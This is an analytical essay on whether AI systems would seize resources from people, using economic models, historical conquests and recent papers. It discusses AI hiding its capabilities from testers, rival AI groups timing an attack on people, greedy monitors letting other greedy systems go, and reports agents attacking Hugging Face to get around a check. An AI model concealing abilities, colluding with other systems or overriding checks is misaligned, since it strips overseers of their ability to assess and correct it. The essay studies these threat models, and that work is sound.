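People tend to care less about each extra unit of wealth as they get richer, which gives the rich a reason not to gamble with what they have. Suppose someone with 100 units could attack a neighbour and end up with either 200 units or nothing. If every unit is worth the same to him, he gains by attacking whenever his chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If he values wealth at its square root, a common way to model this declining value, he needs a chance above about 71 per cent. An AI whose goal required only the 100 units it already had would not attack, whatever its chance of winning.

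Bostrom argued that even an AI with a modest goal, rather than an open-ended one, would have some use for extra resources. But according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with the alternatives, so AI systems pursuing their goals would not be driven to gather extreme amounts of power. The paper itself still takes the case for power-seeking seriously.

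Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much an AI that needed nothing from people would have to care about them to leave them as well off as they were before AI. Let x be the share of all resources that people need for this, b their welfare at that level, and κ what the AI could achieve for its own goal with everything. Leaving people their share costs the AI κx. If it gives their welfare a weight of α and its own goal a weight of 1 − α, it will leave them the share only if

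αb > (1 − α)κx, or α > κx/(κx + b)

In Mohseni's model, b is about 0.63. If people need a fifth of all resources, an AI with a κ of 1 must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.24. That minimum rises to 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The figures depend on the units, but an AI that can always use more resources has to care almost exclusively about people once it is capable enough.

If technology reduced the share that people need as fast as κ grew, the weight would stay at 0.24. Mohseni doubts this could continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. An open-ended goal therefore makes seizure more likely, but nobody knows yet whether future systems will have such a goal.

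### Time

The English company's officers in Bengal wanted to go home rich within a few years. An AI with no natural lifespan should be more patient, unless it expects its developer to replace it soon with a newer model.

Whether replacement matters to an AI depends on what it wants. Clive wanted the fortune for himself, but an AI that wanted a theorem proved might not mind if a successor with the same goal finished the proof. It would have reason to hurry only if it expected the successor to work on something else.

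Patience can also mean waiting for a better moment to attack. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes rival groups of AI systems that grow stronger by waiting but may lose the easiest resources to whichever group strikes first. In an invented example, one group has a 30 per cent chance of defeating people this year and would have an 80 per cent chance next year. If there is a 25 per cent risk that a rival will strike first, waiting gives the group a 60 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If that risk is 70 per cent, waiting gives it only 24 per cent, so it attacks now.

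People might not notice that an AI was waiting. In Mohseni's model, people would halt an AI they recognised as highly capable, but they let apparently weak ones continue because highly capable ones are rare. A capable AI then gains by hiding its abilities, whether or not it means any harm. If continuing is worth 100 units to it and testers have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the concealment, it hides as long as hiding costs less than 30 units. A peaceful record is therefore less reassuring in an AI than in a trading company whose soldiers people could count.

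### Copies

Quarrels within an army can protect its enemies, as at Plassey, where much of the Bengali army did not fight. In Hausken's model, shirking within groups helps keep the peace.

A thousand copies of one AI system with the same goal might not quarrel over pay, spoils or obedience, which would make a large attack easier to organise. But copies can receive different instructions and learn different things as they work. Most of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on the same model, and hundreds joined in, but at least one refused.

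Copying also creates a risk for the taker. A developer who catches one copy stealing has reason to suspect them all and can switch them all off, whereas a baker who catches a thief learns little about his other customers. If 100 copies each steal once and owners have a 1 per cent chance of detecting each theft, the chance of detecting at least one is 63 per cent. Repeated small thefts are therefore riskier for copies than for unconnected human thieves, unless businesses rely on the system too heavily to switch it off.

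### Dependence on chips, power and repair

The Hudson's Bay Company left the trappers free because it needed their skill. Today's AI systems need people at least as much. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. An AI that seized a data centre would still need those firms to replace its chips, and people to supply power and repair equipment.

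This dependence discourages seizure today, but it would end if robots could run the whole supply chain. Even before then, it would not protect everyone. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. An electrician could not demand a high price for cooperating, as TSMC could, because the AI could easily find another electrician.

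A taker that depends on other people can also force them to work, as the Dutch planters did at Banda. Chip engineers work in a few large buildings, so they would be much easier to guard than trappers, though a guard might not notice deliberately bad work.

### Character

People usually learn as children not to steal, and they inherit a fear of pain and death that makes threats effective. An AI's dispositions come from training, which need not produce either restraint. An AI may also lack the human desires for revenge and glory that have led people to fight even when they had more to lose than to gain.

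Training text can teach a model restraint in seeking resources. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what people write about AI influences how models behave, so predictions of hostile AI may be partly self-fulfilling. It includes an imaginary lecture about an AI that is wary of extra resources if accepting them might weaken human oversight. But training can also reward results regardless of how the model gets them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have learned to pursue passing tests that way.

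The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will give them drives to survive, dominate and gather resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that developers choose which systems to keep, so the process is closer to domestication, in which farmers produce tame animals by breeding from the calmest. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry nevertheless calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in computers as well as in nature. He thinks the argument from instrumental convergence rests on more disputed assumptions.

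Mohseni's model suggests how strict the breeders would have to be. Suppose that well-behaved systems leave people 20 per cent of the resources, greedy ones leave nothing, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the greedy systems and take away 80 per cent of their resources, greedy systems lose 40 per cent on average. That is more than the 20 per cent that well-behaved systems give up, so the well-behaved systems spread. If monitors catch only one in five, the average loss falls to 16 per cent and the greedy systems spread instead.

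If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, greedy monitors may let other greedy systems go. If they do, greedy systems would take over once they made up more than half of the population.

### AI as an instrument of human takers

Most AI systems today acquire things for the company or state that runs them. If a firm tells its AI to take a rival's designs, the firm is the taker and the AI is its tool.

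Carvalho thinks the more pressing danger is "not AI vs Humans, but rather Humans vs Humans". In his account, the rich and powerful have always needed other people. A feudal lord could not grow his own food, so he protected the peasants who grew it. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because strikes and riots could stop production. AI and robots could end this dependence.

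Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today, the family sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and spends the profits on food and services. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that farm, cook and build for the family. It would then need few workers or customers, and the state would have few transactions to tax. Public schools and hospitals would no longer benefit the family, so it would have no selfish reason to support them. In such a world, Carvalho expects market power to grow into "the power to expropriate by various means".

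In Olson's terms, the owners would lose their encompassing interest in everyone else. This would remove one reason to help other people without, by itself, giving the owners a reason to rob them. A family whose robots provided everything it wanted might leave its neighbours alone, unless it also wanted their land or feared them. Carvalho presents the worst outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but extreme. He thinks economic power would be less concentrated if every country could afford to run its own AI.

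AI can also make it easier for human rulers to use force, as a standing army did for the United States. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases reduced it. A ruler who relied on machines would also not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

In other ways, human ownership discourages seizure. A court can fine a company or imprison its directors, which gives owners a reason to stop their AI from stealing. This threat is less effective when an owner sets a target without asking how the AI will meet it. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, for example. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) criticises policies that treat AI purely as an instrument, because AI systems can affect society in ways that nobody can fully predict or trace to one person.

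Making AI systems more obedient would therefore reduce the danger that they take things for themselves, but it might increase the danger from owners who want to take things, because obedient systems are more useful to such owners. As Mohseni puts it, the question then becomes how much the people who control the AI care about everyone else.

### Whether the logic survives without equal strength

Thompson argues that the comparison with people holds despite such differences, because any AI with a goal will "economize". It will choose the means that uses the fewest resources, since that leaves more for the goal itself. Credible sanctions should therefore work even on an AI with very strange aims. Economizing does not require a human mind, and Thompson points out that economists have used the same approach to explain how birds and termites behave.

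The behavior of the agents in the game Gathering supports Thompson's argument, since they responded to the gains from attacking without having learned anything from people. But an AI can also misjudge what it will gain or lose by its choices. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around a check that did not exist. Thompson's argument can help predict which way an AI will respond to a penalty it knows about, but not how large the penalty has to be to deter it.

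The opposing argument is that people restrained themselves because they were roughly equal in strength. Thomas Hobbes observed that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a trick or with the help of others. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if rational creatures too weak to resist us lived among us, we ought to treat them gently. But in his view justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our will.

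Mohseni makes a similar argument about bargaining with an AI that does not care about people. People's leverage over it comes from the share of its output it would lose without their help and the share they could destroy if talks failed. To stay as well off as they were before AI, they need these two shares to add up to more than the share of resources they require.

Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 70 per cent of its output without them, they could make a good bargain. If it would lose only 5 per cent and they could destroy another 10 per cent, they could not, because the AI's total loss would be less than the 20 per cent they need. The share they could destroy also shrinks as the AI grows, since 10 units of damage is 10 per cent of an output of 100 but 1 per cent of an output of 1,000.

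Even with enough leverage, a good bargain is possible but not certain. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Many Native American nations signed treaties in that position. A peaceful agreement can therefore leave the weaker side much worse off.

The historical cases fit Mohseni's argument better than Hume's. The Hudson's Bay Company's trappers show that unequal strength alone did not lead to conquest. But the weaker side was in much more danger when the stronger side neither needed nor feared it. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI systems will eventually neither need nor fear humans.

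The writer Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but only if the AI can get what it wants without using anything people have. An AI can make people poorer without seizing anything if it outbids them for land and energy. Landowners may be happy to sell to it even as rents rise beyond what tenants can afford.

### What historical analogies can support

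Some critics reject such comparisons altogether. *But AI is Different* sets out the view that AI differs from people in kind, so human precedents do not carry over. It gives the example of arguing that people could control AI systems because rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. On this view, that history is weak evidence because enslaved people had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.

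*Precedents for the Unprecedented* defends analogies by pairing thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with real cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. These cases show that the worries are not fantasies. But a collection of disasters, like a list of famous conquests, leaves out the cases that ended harmlessly. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, acknowledged that his examples are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

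Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and count how many turned out badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such classes for advanced AI while accepting that it is in a real sense unprecedented. Choosing the class is difficult, and someone who thinks of AI as a new technology will start from a much lower risk than someone who thinks of it as a conquering army.

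*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and energy. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and that private firms develop much of it. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. People can use it to find concepts, avoid repeating policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. They can also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

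Finn (2025), in *False Parallels*, calls for more nuanced and clearly defined comparisons. For findings about seizure, that means identifying the human trait each one depends on. Credible punishment deters anyone with something to lose, so its deterrent effect should carry over to many AI systems. The students who moved from theft to trade relied on returning favours, which an AI might not do.

The table gives the likely direction of each difference. The ratings of confidence are judgments, since nobody has measured these effects.

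| How an AI may differ from people | What this changes | Effect on seizure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal has no point of satisfaction | The gain from taking more | More likely | High if it has such a goal, but nobody knows whether it will |
| Its goal needs very little | The gain from taking more | Less likely | Moderate |
| It has no natural lifespan | The time horizon | Less likely while it needs its victims, more likely if it can replace them | Moderate |
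| It expects a successor with a different goal | The time horizon | More likely | Moderate |
| It can act as many copies | The difficulty of organising force and the risk of detection | Large attacks more likely, repeated small thefts less likely | Low |
| It needs chips, power and repairs from people | What it loses by harming them | Less likely | High today, low for the future |
| Its character comes from training | Restraint when nobody can punish it | Could go either way | Low |
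| It acts for a human owner | Who gains and whom a court can punish | Less likely if owners fear the law, more likely if they want to take and no longer need other people | Moderate |
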